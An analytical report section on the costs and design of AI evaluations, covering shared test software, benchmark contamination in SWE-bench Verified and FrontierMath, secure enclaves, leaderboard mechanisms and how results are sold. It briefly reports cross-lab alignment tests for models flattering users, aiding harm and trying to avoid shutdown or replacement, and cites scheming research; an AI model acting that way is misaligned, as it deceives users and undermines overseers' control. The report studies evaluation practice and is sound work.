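Evaluators can share some costs without merging. The UK AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, the test software that METR adopted, so other evaluators do not have to write their own. Suppose software accounts for $150,000 of the $600,000 cost of building the capability test. Ten separate evaluators using the same free program would each spend $550,000 instead of $700,000. After subtracting the cost of writing the program once, the total saving would be $1.35 million, a quarter of the saving from using a single evaluator.

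The ten evaluators would still keep their own tasks and judgement, so a badly written task would mislead only one of them, but a fault in the shared program could affect all ten. METR could check Inspect against its old software, but evaluators that have used only one program have nothing to compare it with.

Esposito and Zhang would go further by having publicly funded institutes build and maintain the test suites, as national laboratories maintain standards of measurement. If an institute supplied the capability test free of charge, each evaluator would pay only the $100,000 for access and for running the test. But ten evaluators using the same tasks would provide little protection against a flaw in those tasks.

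Evaluators can also share results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format and a public collection that held more than 200,000 summary results from over a hundred data contributions by May 2026. The results came from 31 different test programs and formats. *Every Eval Ever* conservatively estimates that rerunning the evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

That estimate is the closest thing to a measured saving from sharing, but it gives the cost of replacing the collection. The actual saving depends on how many people would otherwise have run the same tests. Sharing a result saves money only if someone else needs it, and the collection covers thousands of less common models and benchmarks. The 25 most popular of each account for barely a quarter of the results.

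Hugging Face argues that using each result from an expensive benchmark twice would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined. This is plausible for benchmarks that require training a model from scratch, because no general method exists for shortening them. It is doubtful for tests of agents, because using every result twice would halve the cost, while dropping the least informative tasks already cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to Hugging Face's own figures. Sharing results does, however, keep all the detail that a shortened test loses.

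Governments have also tried to reduce repeated testing. In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, announced an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. The two would design tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could then have Scale test their models once and share the results with a network of institutes in ten countries. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale was the first outside evaluator the institute had authorised to assess models on its behalf.

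Institutes could save money by sharing a single test. If ten institutes each spent $100,000 to access and test one developer's model, they would spend $1 million in total, compared with $100,000 for a single shared test. Scale also argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities of their own, although it had an obvious interest in saying so. Neither the announcement nor FedScoop's report gives figures for the saving.

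The agreement let developers decide whether to share their results, so they could withhold bad ones. Scale's main business is also selling services to the kind of company it would be testing. An institute that relies on Scale's results learns less about how to test models itself, which would make it less able to notice a mistake.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a more ambitious solution, an international consortium of developers and evaluators that would also advise governments. It would accredit evaluators for particular risks and decide which of them tested each leading system, so developers could not choose the most lenient. It would also ensure that someone was working on every serious risk and that important results were still checked independently. Less advanced systems could go through routine tests, leaving the scarcest experts free to test the newest ones.

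A central consortium could reduce the cost of making arrangements. If 10 developers, 8 evaluators and 10 governments each dealt directly with every member of the other two groups, they would need 260 relationships. If each dealt only with the consortium, they would need 28. The consortium would still have to settle the details of access for each evaluation, so costs would fall by a much smaller proportion than the number of relationships.

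The plan also has drawbacks. The consortium would need to fix the price of evaluations, which might require an exemption from competition law. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest limiting the number of accredited evaluators for each risk, so that evaluators compete for places by being rigorous. But the limit would also protect accredited evaluators from new competitors. Developers would also belong to the body that decides who evaluates them.

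Developers can also run tests they have already built on one another's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, with some external safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists the behaviours Anthropic looked for, including flattering users, helping them do harm and trying to avoid being shut down or replaced. The exercise covered four OpenAI models and two from Anthropic, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*

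Both companies had already paid for their tests, so the exercise added only the costs of providing access, running the tests and interpreting the results. It also exposed each company's models to methods that its own staff had not designed. OpenAI (2025) gave this as a reason for taking part, because it helped to keep testing models against new and challenging scenarios. But by the time the two companies published their findings in August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was not among the models tested.

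The companies were also competitors, and each might have judged the other leniently in the hope of similar treatment. The arrangement would be hard to extend to the whole industry. Ten developers that all tested one another would have to carry out 90 evaluations, whereas a single independent evaluator would need ten.

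## Publishing scores while keeping the test secret

Besides becoming too easy for new models, a test can lose its value in four ways:

- Published items enter the training data of later models.
- A developer receives the items when an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers.
- Repeated scores reveal the hidden answers statistically.
- A developer trains its models for the kind of task in the test without seeing any of the items.

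Keeping the items secret is the obvious defence, but it works much better against the first problem than against the others. It also stops outsiders from checking whether the items are any good.

### Published items in training data

A model that can solve 60% of a test's items will score 68% if it has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the test, because it gets all the memorised items right and 60% of the rest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of such contamination. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that contamination inflates the scores of larger models more. A contaminated test can therefore exaggerate progress as models grow.

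SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, lost its value partly in this way. A model receives a description of a fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects and must write a repair that passes a set of automatic checks. The model does not see the checks during the test, but the faults and their repairs come from public websites that many developers use for training data. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500.

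In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty checks and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty checks, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some checks required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected repairs that worked.

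OpenAI had picked problems that models tended to fail, so this rate does not apply to all 500. But the 82 faulty problems alone made up 16% of the benchmark. If the rest were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would have scored 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score. In one of them, the checks required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's later release notes. Such knowledge could help a real programmer, but here it let the model pass by using information about how the project later changed.

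OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their repairs, and Google's model did so when given only a problem's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. OpenAI published examples of what the models reproduced but did not estimate how much contamination had raised their scores.

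OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its findings were just as damaging to its own models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Private, rotating and retired items

An evaluator can avoid this kind of contamination by never publishing its test items. If anyone can download the model, the evaluator can run the test on its own computers, so the developer never receives the items either.

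Outsiders cannot audit a secret test the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. If 16% of the items in a private test were faulty, the best models would stall at about 84%, and readers might conclude that AI had reached a limit. Only the evaluator, or an auditor it trusted with the items, could discover that faulty items were the cause.

Publishing a few sample items helps a little. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, had 350 problems, 12 of them public, when Our World in Data described it. If 16% of a test's items were faulty, a random sample of 12 would include at least one faulty item 88% of the time. But an evaluator is likely to choose its best items as samples.

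Another defence is to keep replacing the items. LiveBench, a general test of language models, updates its tasks every month using recent sources, so a model cannot have seen the newest tasks in training. The evaluator has to keep paying for new items, and scores from different months become harder to compare. Suppose a test has 600 items and the evaluator replaces 100 each month. If models find the new items 10 percentage points harder, their scores will fall by 1.7 points in the first month even though the models have not changed. The evaluator can correct for this by running some older models on the new items, which adds to the cost.

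Rotation also lets the evaluator publish retired items. Outsiders can then check them for faults, although in this example a faulty item could distort scores for six months before anyone outside saw it. Retired items also show developers what kind of task to expect. OpenAI recommends protecting published items with passwords and marking them with distinctive strings of text, which help keep the items out of training data only if developers filter for them.

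### Tests on the developer's servers

Most leading commercial models run only on computers that their developers control, so an evaluator has to send its questions there. ARC Prize therefore keeps two unpublished sets of puzzles, a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models and a fully private one. Companies whose models have taken the semi-private test have received its puzzles. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say that OpenAI's o3 took only the semi-private test because of this risk of exposure. The best-protected puzzles therefore cannot be used to test some of the models that people most want to know about.

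An evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to record its questions. Some developers offer customers a service with no data retention, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether developers use it for outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify that they had kept the promise. Evaluators also have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse.

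Sharing a test among many developers makes it cheaper but also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten developers had a 3% chance of accidentally keeping the test items in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 26%. That developer's models might then gain an unfair advantage over the others.

Developers have secrets of their own to protect. Bucknall and colleagues define a "mutual privacy problem" as a situation in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. In symbols, it exists when

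P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

where P_D is what the developer wants to keep private, R_E is what the evaluator needs from the developer, and P_E and R_D are the same things with the roles reversed. The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets, and ∅ is an empty set.

An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities may need a version of the model without its safeguards. The developer will want to be sure the evaluator uses this version only as agreed. The easiest way to check is to read the evaluator's questions, but that reveals the test to the developer.

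Even the test method may need to stay secret. Volkswagen sold cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned down the emission controls at other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its model and controls the system throughout the test.

Secrecy can also make an evaluation worse. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide most of this help by telling evaluators more about the model. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they would remain more independent.

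Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that the public should be able to examine how evaluators work. They suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that only tests on sensitive subjects such as national security would need the most secrecy. Accreditation would help users identify competent evaluators, but it might not catch individual faulty test items.

### Computing that hides both the test and the model

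*TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to run a private test without showing the test items to the developer or the model to the evaluator. A third party that both sides trust can receive the model and the items and run the test. Alternatively, both sides can encrypt what they hold and send it to a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look inside.

An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory and produces a signed fingerprint of the software running there. Trask and colleagues use it as follows:

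1. One side rents an enclave from a cloud computing company and loads software that both sides have agreed on.
2. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches this software.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test items, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews and approves the code that will run the test.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

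The fourth step is difficult because the code may itself contain trade secrets. If an evaluator cannot read the developer's code, it cannot tell whether that code copies the test items and sends them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data anywhere.

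*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The test took under two hours after setup, but both the model (GPT-2) and the biology questions were already public. Anthropic could also read the code that put the questions to the model.

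In 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the model's answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

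The protection was weaker than the design intended. The evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of the code that ran the model, because removing all of Google's proprietary code from it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that verified the fingerprint.

An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude. In this case Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so it could have gained from seeing the prompts. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust it more than they would have if someone else had run the enclave.

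The pilot used a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues claim that enclaves add less than 5% to the cost of computing, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. They say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

An enclave's signed fingerprint, unlike an ordinary published result, can prove which code produced a score. But if neither the developer nor the public can see the test items, fewer people can notice a bad one.

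### What repeated scores reveal

An enclave still has to release a score, and a developer that receives enough scores can work out some of the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a simple attack on machine-learning competitions where contestants submit answers many times and see a score each time.

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows none of the answers submits 500 answer sheets filled in at random. By luck, about half will score 50% or better. The contestant keeps those sheets and makes a new one using their majority answer to each question. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and combining them strengthens this advantage. By a rough calculation, the new sheet would score about 58%, although the contestant would still get only 50% on fresh questions.

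A team that tries many small changes to its model and keeps whichever ones raise the score will gradually fit the model to the test's particular items, even if it doesn't intend to.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, is to publish less. It works like this:

1. The evaluator calculates the new submission's score on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the contestant's best published score by more than a set margin, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
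3. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes the old best score again.

The table shows five submissions with a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Submission | Score on hidden items | Ordinary leaderboard | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1% | 70.1% | 70% |
| 2 | 71.4% | 71.4% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 70% |
| 4 | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.6% | 73.6% | 72% |

An ordinary leaderboard shows the contestant that the third submission did slightly better than the second, and the contestant can build on that difference even if it was luck. The Ladder publishes the same score for both submissions, so the contestant can't see the difference.

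Blum and Hardt define a leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published best score and the true quality of the best submission so far. With k submissions and n hidden items, they proved that:

Ladder error ≤ about (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Ordinary leaderboard error ≥ about √(k / n)

"About" here means that the formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the error can grow but not its size in percentage points. The first formula is a limit on the Ladder's error that will very probably hold whatever contestants do. The second is the error that the random-sheet attack can cause on an ordinary leaderboard. With 4,000 items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only 13%.

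It is hard to know in advance what margin to use, so Blum and Hardt designed a version of the Ladder that sets the margin automatically, by checking whether each improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. They tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle, and the rankings hardly changed. The Ladder therefore did little harm there, but it also had little to correct, because contestants had not overfitted much.

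The Ladder is less suited to many AI evaluations. It needs many test items, because halving the limit on its error takes about eight times as many. Some tests of advanced AI have only a few dozen. The Ladder also assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that entered 27 variants of a model under separate names, as Meta did on Arena, could require 27 times as many items.

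Users also learn less from a Ladder. If a developer's new model is worse than its last one, the published score stays the same. This may be acceptable in a competition, but customers need to see the lower score to know when a new model refuses dangerous requests less reliably.

### FrontierMath

The Ladder is useful only if the evaluator controls who can calculate a score. OpenAI could calculate its own scores on most of FrontierMath because it had the problems and the answers.

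Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled o3 and reported that it had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, an updated version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Most outsiders and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Epoch had told the mathematicians not to email the problems or put them on shared editing services, to avoid leaks.

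Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had both the problems and the solutions, except for a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not practise on the same problems unless OpenAI agreed.

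Epoch's contract had also prevented it from naming OpenAI without permission. In the LessWrong discussion, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. Epoch promised to tell future contributors who was paying for a benchmark and who would have access to it.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Some commenters wanted this in writing, but a contributor to the benchmark doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had complied. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping the methods that score best, which is the kind of feedback the Ladder restricts. None of the commenters showed that OpenAI had done this. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed o3's score was genuine,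 but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

That test depended on the held-out set. Besiroglu described it as "unseen" by OpenAI, while the lead mathematician said that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch later said that it was finalising a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions prevents a developer from copying them, but a developer with the questions could still pay mathematicians to solve them or train its models on similar problems.

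A set of 50 problems is also too small to detect moderate contamination. Suppose a model solves 24% of the problems whose answers its developer has seen (60 of 250) but only 14% of the held-out problems (7 of 50). Even if the two sets were equally difficult, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. If the held-out problems were harder, the comparison would be even less informative.

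### Training for the kind of task

A developer can tailor its models to a test without seeing any of the items if it knows what kind of task to expect. If a test consists of mathematics questions in English, the developer can concentrate on those and neglect other languages and subjects. Its models may really become better at mathematics, so the score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how useful they are overall.

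*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses game theory to study how an evaluator could encourage developers to work on everything that matters to society. In the paper's model, the evaluator knows only some of the important tasks, while a developer may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. The paper proves that no published list can guarantee the best outcome for society when the evaluator is unaware of some of the tasks.

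Now suppose that the evaluator keeps its list secret and picks one task from it at random. The developer's best strategy is to give each task as much weight as its chance, in the developer's opinion, of being the one picked. If those chances match the tasks' importance to society, the developer will build the model that is best for society. Otherwise, the loss is at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where μ is each task's share of importance to society, π is the chance that the developer gives it of appearing in the test, and B is the largest difference there can be between two models' scores on one task. TV measures how far apart μ and π are. It is half the sum of the differences between them.

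Suppose four tasks matter to society, with importance 40% for programming, 30% for mathematics, 20% for medical advice and 10% for refusing dangerous requests. The developer thinks their chances of being in the test are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. TV is half the sum of the differences, 10 + 0 + 5 + 5, or 10%. If B is 50 points, society loses at most 20 points. But if the developer is sure that the test covers only programming and mathematics, each equally likely, TV is 30% and the formula gives a limit of 60 points, which guarantees nothing because no loss here can exceed 50 points.

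The evaluator in this example may not have a test for medical advice. A developer can still be motivated to improve its system's medical advice if it thinks a secret test might cover it. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that a poorly informed evaluator reveal less to a well-informed developer. This relies on the developer overestimating the evaluator, which may not happen if the developer knows the evaluator's staff and past work. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs can't always be measured.

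A single task also makes for a very noisy score. Using more tasks reduces the noise, but developers learn faster what the evaluator tends to test. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each round, developers see which ones it used, and there are N possible tasks in all, the limit on society's loss after t rounds is

4B × kt / (kt + N)

This assumes that the developer knows of every task and starts with beliefs that match society's priorities. Suppose there are 400 possible tasks and the evaluator tests monthly. With 10 tasks a month, the limit reaches 23% of its maximum after a year. With 40 tasks a month, it reaches 55%, but the scores are half as noisy.

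An evaluator can reverse this loss by finding what its tests miss and adding it. It could find these gaps through users' complaints about failures that no test predicted, or by comparing its tests with a list of languages and skills. In the model, the evaluator moves a fixed share of the test's weight towards such a gap each round. If that share is 10%, the part of the limit that comes from the test's original bias falls to 28% of its starting value after 12 rounds, although some random error remains. Developers still learn what the evaluator tests, but the tests move closer to what society needs.

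Replacing old test items with new ones of the same kind prevents memorisation, but developers can still specialise in the same tasks.

Truong and colleagues checked their results in a simulation built from 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 of 400 tasks. The loss from leakage kept growing if the evaluator never updated its tests, but rose and then fell if it did. The worst combination was to publish many tasks and update rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is what many benchmarks do. However, the loss was small throughout, at less than 0.01 on a scale where models scored between about 0.25 and 0.55.

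Frequent updating may also be unrealistic. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year. They also acknowledge that private tests can reduce public accountability.

### A simulated market with private tests

Dave and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, simulated how private tests might affect a whole market. In the simulation, six AI developers compete for 51 groups of users over 40 monthly rounds, and an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media also take part. Each developer's models have six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the users whose needs best match what that benchmark tests.

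One simulation study compared a market in which every benchmark was public with one in which every benchmark was private. In ten runs with language models making the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, private tests narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. They widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In 50 runs with simple rules instead of language models, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

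The results were mixed because the simulated private tests weight the six abilities differently from the public ones. Dave and colleagues use this difference to represent several things at once, including contamination, training for the test and how evaluators write private items.

Suppose models score 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. A public clinical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning gives them a score of 57. If the private version is 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning, the score rises to 61, although the models are no better at helping doctors. If the public score already overstated users' satisfaction, the private score overstates it more. If a public test is instead 65% reasoning and its private version is 45% reasoning, the score falls from 63 to 59.

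Dave and colleagues checked this explanation by making the tests private without changing their weights. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the rule-based runs, at least 93% of the effect came from scoring the same abilities differently. On most benchmarks, making the tests private had no detectable effect on abilities. The simulation therefore gives little support to Truong and colleagues' idea that private tests change what developers work on, but it was not designed to test that idea.

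The simulation also can't show which real benchmarks would become more misleading if they were private. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and calculated users' satisfaction from a formula. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the initial set of benchmarks, private tests never widened the gap for clinical or legal reasoning in the rule-based runs. When they counted only the users who care most about safety, the result reversed on four of the 13 benchmarks. The simulated market has no new entrants, and its developers do no internal safety testing. Dave and colleagues say the simulation doesn't predict any real market, and they present their results as hypotheses for others to test.

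## Releasing results in limited form

An evaluator that keeps its test items secret must still decide how much of each result to release, to whom and when. Full publication gives away results the evaluator could have sold, and it can expose a developer's secrets or show others how to reproduce something dangerous. A short summary avoids these problems but leaves users unable to check the conclusion.

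### Paying for a report before reading it

An insurer offered a report on an AI system for $50,000 cannot tell what the report is worth until it has read it, and then it has no need to pay. Arrow described this problem in his 1962 essay, and economists call it Arrow's paradox.

The insurer can still estimate what the report is worth on average. If the report has a 10% chance of revealing a fault in time to avoid $600,000 in claims, it is worth $60,000. But to make this estimate, the insurer has to know what the report covers and how far to trust the evaluator.

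A reputation for careful work can provide that trust. If a careful report costs the evaluator $30,000 to produce and a careless one costs $5,000, carelessness saves $25,000. But if the insurer notices and stops buying, the evaluator loses a profit of $20,000 a year. If the insurer would otherwise have stayed for two more years, that loss is $40,000, more than the evaluator saved. Reputation gives less protection when mistakes are rarely discovered. If an evaluator calls a system safe when it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 98% chance that 20 years will pass without a catastrophe to expose the error.

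The evaluator can also give buyers an old report as a sample of its work, although it will choose one of its best. Buyers learn more from an extract of the new report, but the evaluator then has less left to sell.

An AI agent can read a report and then forget it completely, which a human buyer cannot do. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) builds on an earlier design, the Information Bazaar, in which a buyer's AI agent inspects information and decides whether to buy it. If the agent declines, the buyer never sees the information.

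However, inspecting a report doesn't tell the agent what the seller has left out. In the paper's example, a buyer has to forecast an event with a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises the chance to 40%, but a second piece, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. An AI evaluator could hold two such pieces of information if a model failed a safety test and the evaluator then found that the test was partly faulty.

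The buyer's payoff in the example is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens. An agent that has seen only the first piece of information expects to gain

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.31

An agent that has seen both pieces expects to gain only 0.04. The seller can therefore charge about seven times as much by hiding the context.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh address this by letting sellers offer the agent information about the information. Before buying the safety report, the agent could consider a $500 note from another evaluator that has checked the test. It could also consider offers of information about that note, and so on up to a fixed depth. The agent remembers only what it buys. They prove that a buyer that doesn't yet know what sellers will offer should prefer this procedure to any other that limits the buyer to information it has paid for.

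An agent that forgets everything it read still reports whether it will buy. If the insurer's agent buys only reports that contain bad news, the insurer can infer from a refusal that the news is good, and the evaluator earns nothing for that information. The evaluator also needs the developer's permission to show the agent any confidential material.

### Certifiers that reveal very little

An evaluator can avoid Arrow's paradox by charging developers instead of users. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier paid this way may have good reason to reveal almost nothing.

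In a simple case of his model, product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers value a product of quality 1 at $1 million. Each seller knows the quality of its own product. A single certifier can measure quality perfectly at no cost, and it announces in advance what it will charge and what it will reveal.

Suppose first that the certifier reveals each seller's exact quality. The most profitable fee is then $250,000. Sellers with quality above 0.5 pay it, while the rest go uncertified and sell for their group's average value, which is also $250,000. A seller with quality of exactly 0.5 would keep $250,000 with or without certification. Since half the sellers pay, the certifier earns an average of $125,000 per seller.

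Now suppose the certificate shows only that the seller has been to the certifier. If buyers assume that any seller without a certificate has quality 0, they will pay nothing for its product. If every seller has a certificate, buyers pay the average value, $500,000. The certifier can therefore charge $499,000, and even the worst seller gains $1,000 by paying. Buyers learn nothing about quality from the certificate, and the certifier earns about four times as much as it did by revealing everything.

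This works only because buyers are so suspicious of uncertified sellers. If buyers expected nobody to have a certificate, they would pay uncertified sellers the average price, and a certificate would be worthless. In another version of the model, the certifier reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

Competition can change the outcome. Suppose a second certifier offers to publish exact quality for $100,000. Sellers were keeping almost nothing under the first certifier, so nearly every seller with quality above 0.1 gains by switching. Further competition would push the fee down towards the cost of testing. Lizzeri found that competing certifiers can end up disclosing everything, but in his model certifiers never lie to win customers.

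Several of Lizzeri's assumptions do not fit AI evaluators. His certifier cares only about fees, but METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it would earn nothing from an uninformative certificate. Donors also fund evaluators partly because they want the public to know the results. Lizzeri also assumes that the certifier sets the terms, but AI evaluators usually have to accept the developer's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A donor-funded evaluator may therefore reveal little because the developer will not let it reveal more.

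A developer can falsely reassure the public by saying that outsiders tested its model but revealing little about what they found. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what to publish. A one-line statement from the evaluator can prevent false reassurance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* states that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which makes it hard to mistake Apollo's involvement for approval.

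### Selling imprecise information or selling in stages

Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed in 1986 that a seller of financial information may earn more by making it less accurate. When investors know a share's value precisely, their trading moves its price, and anyone can read the price for free. In a simplified version of their model, the most that each investor would pay for a report is

fee = ½ × ln(1 + s / (1 + s²))

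where s is the precision of the report, and all the other quantities in the model, such as the amount of unrelated trading, equal 1. The s on top represents what investors learn from their own reports, and the s² below represents what the share price reveals to everyone. The fee is about 0.20 when s is 1, but only about 0.05 when s is 10, which is no more than when s is 0.1. A seller with very accurate information would therefore add random errors to it. It would give each investor different errors, so that the share price never reveals exactly what any one of them bought.

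An evaluator that sold early results to investment funds might gain from adding errors to them. But a hospital loses nothing when another hospital reads the same report, so errors would only make the report less valuable to both. Users with different versions might also reach different conclusions about whether a system was safe.

Selling information in stages helps when neither side can rely on the other to keep its promises. If a $50,000 report has ten equally valuable chapters and the evaluator sends one after each payment of $5,000, neither side ever has more than $5,000 at risk.

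In 2016, Johannes Hörner and Andrzej Skrzypacz modelled an expert who can prove her competence to a firm. The firm has no reason to pay once it has seen the proof, so she earns more by releasing it gradually. Sometimes she does best by giving part of it away at the start and selling the rest in small pieces. She still captures only part of its value unless a third party is involved. Selling a safety report this way would be risky, because a buyer who stopped paying partway through might never learn of a serious fault described later.

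### Four ways to limit a release

| Release rule | What it protects | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| A grade instead of a full score | Secrecy of test items, and fee income if developers pay | Differences between systems with the same grade |
| A free headline with paid detail | Income from users | The evidence needed to check the headline |
| Delay | Income from early buyers, or safety while the developer makes repairs | Use of the result while it is fresh |
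| A full report for governments and a public summary | Dangerous details and trade secrets | The means to check the conclusion |

Grades are easy to understand and give developers less feedback about a secret test than exact scores do. If a grade covers 20 points on a 100-point scale, a user who assumes each system is in the middle of its grade will typically be wrong by about 6 points. This matters little if the score is that uncertain anyway. But two systems with almost the same score can look very different if a grade boundary falls between them, and a developer whose system has just reached a grade has little reason to improve it until the next grade is within reach.

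The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades whole companies on safety. Anthropic received the highest grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Like METR's tests of openly available models, an index of this kind can report poor results for a company that would never have paid to be evaluated.

If an evaluator gives away the headline result and sells the details, everyone learns something, but buyers will pay less. In the earlier paywall example, a test cost $400,000 and was worth between $5,000 and $50,000 to each of 100 users, or $1.25 million in total. The table shows what happens if the free headline provides part of that value and the evaluator charges the most profitable single price for the rest.

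| Share of the value in the free headline | Price of the rest | Income | Value received by all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $600,000 | $950,000 |
| A quarter | $11,250 | $450,000 | $1,025,000 |
| Half | $7,500 | $300,000 | $1,100,000 |

Users benefit most from a headline that contains half the value of the full results, but publishing it leaves the evaluator unable to pay for the test. The evaluator could cover the cost by publishing a vaguer headline.

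Arena, a commercial rater, publishes its rankings for free but reports the results of anonymous tests of unreleased models privately to the developer.

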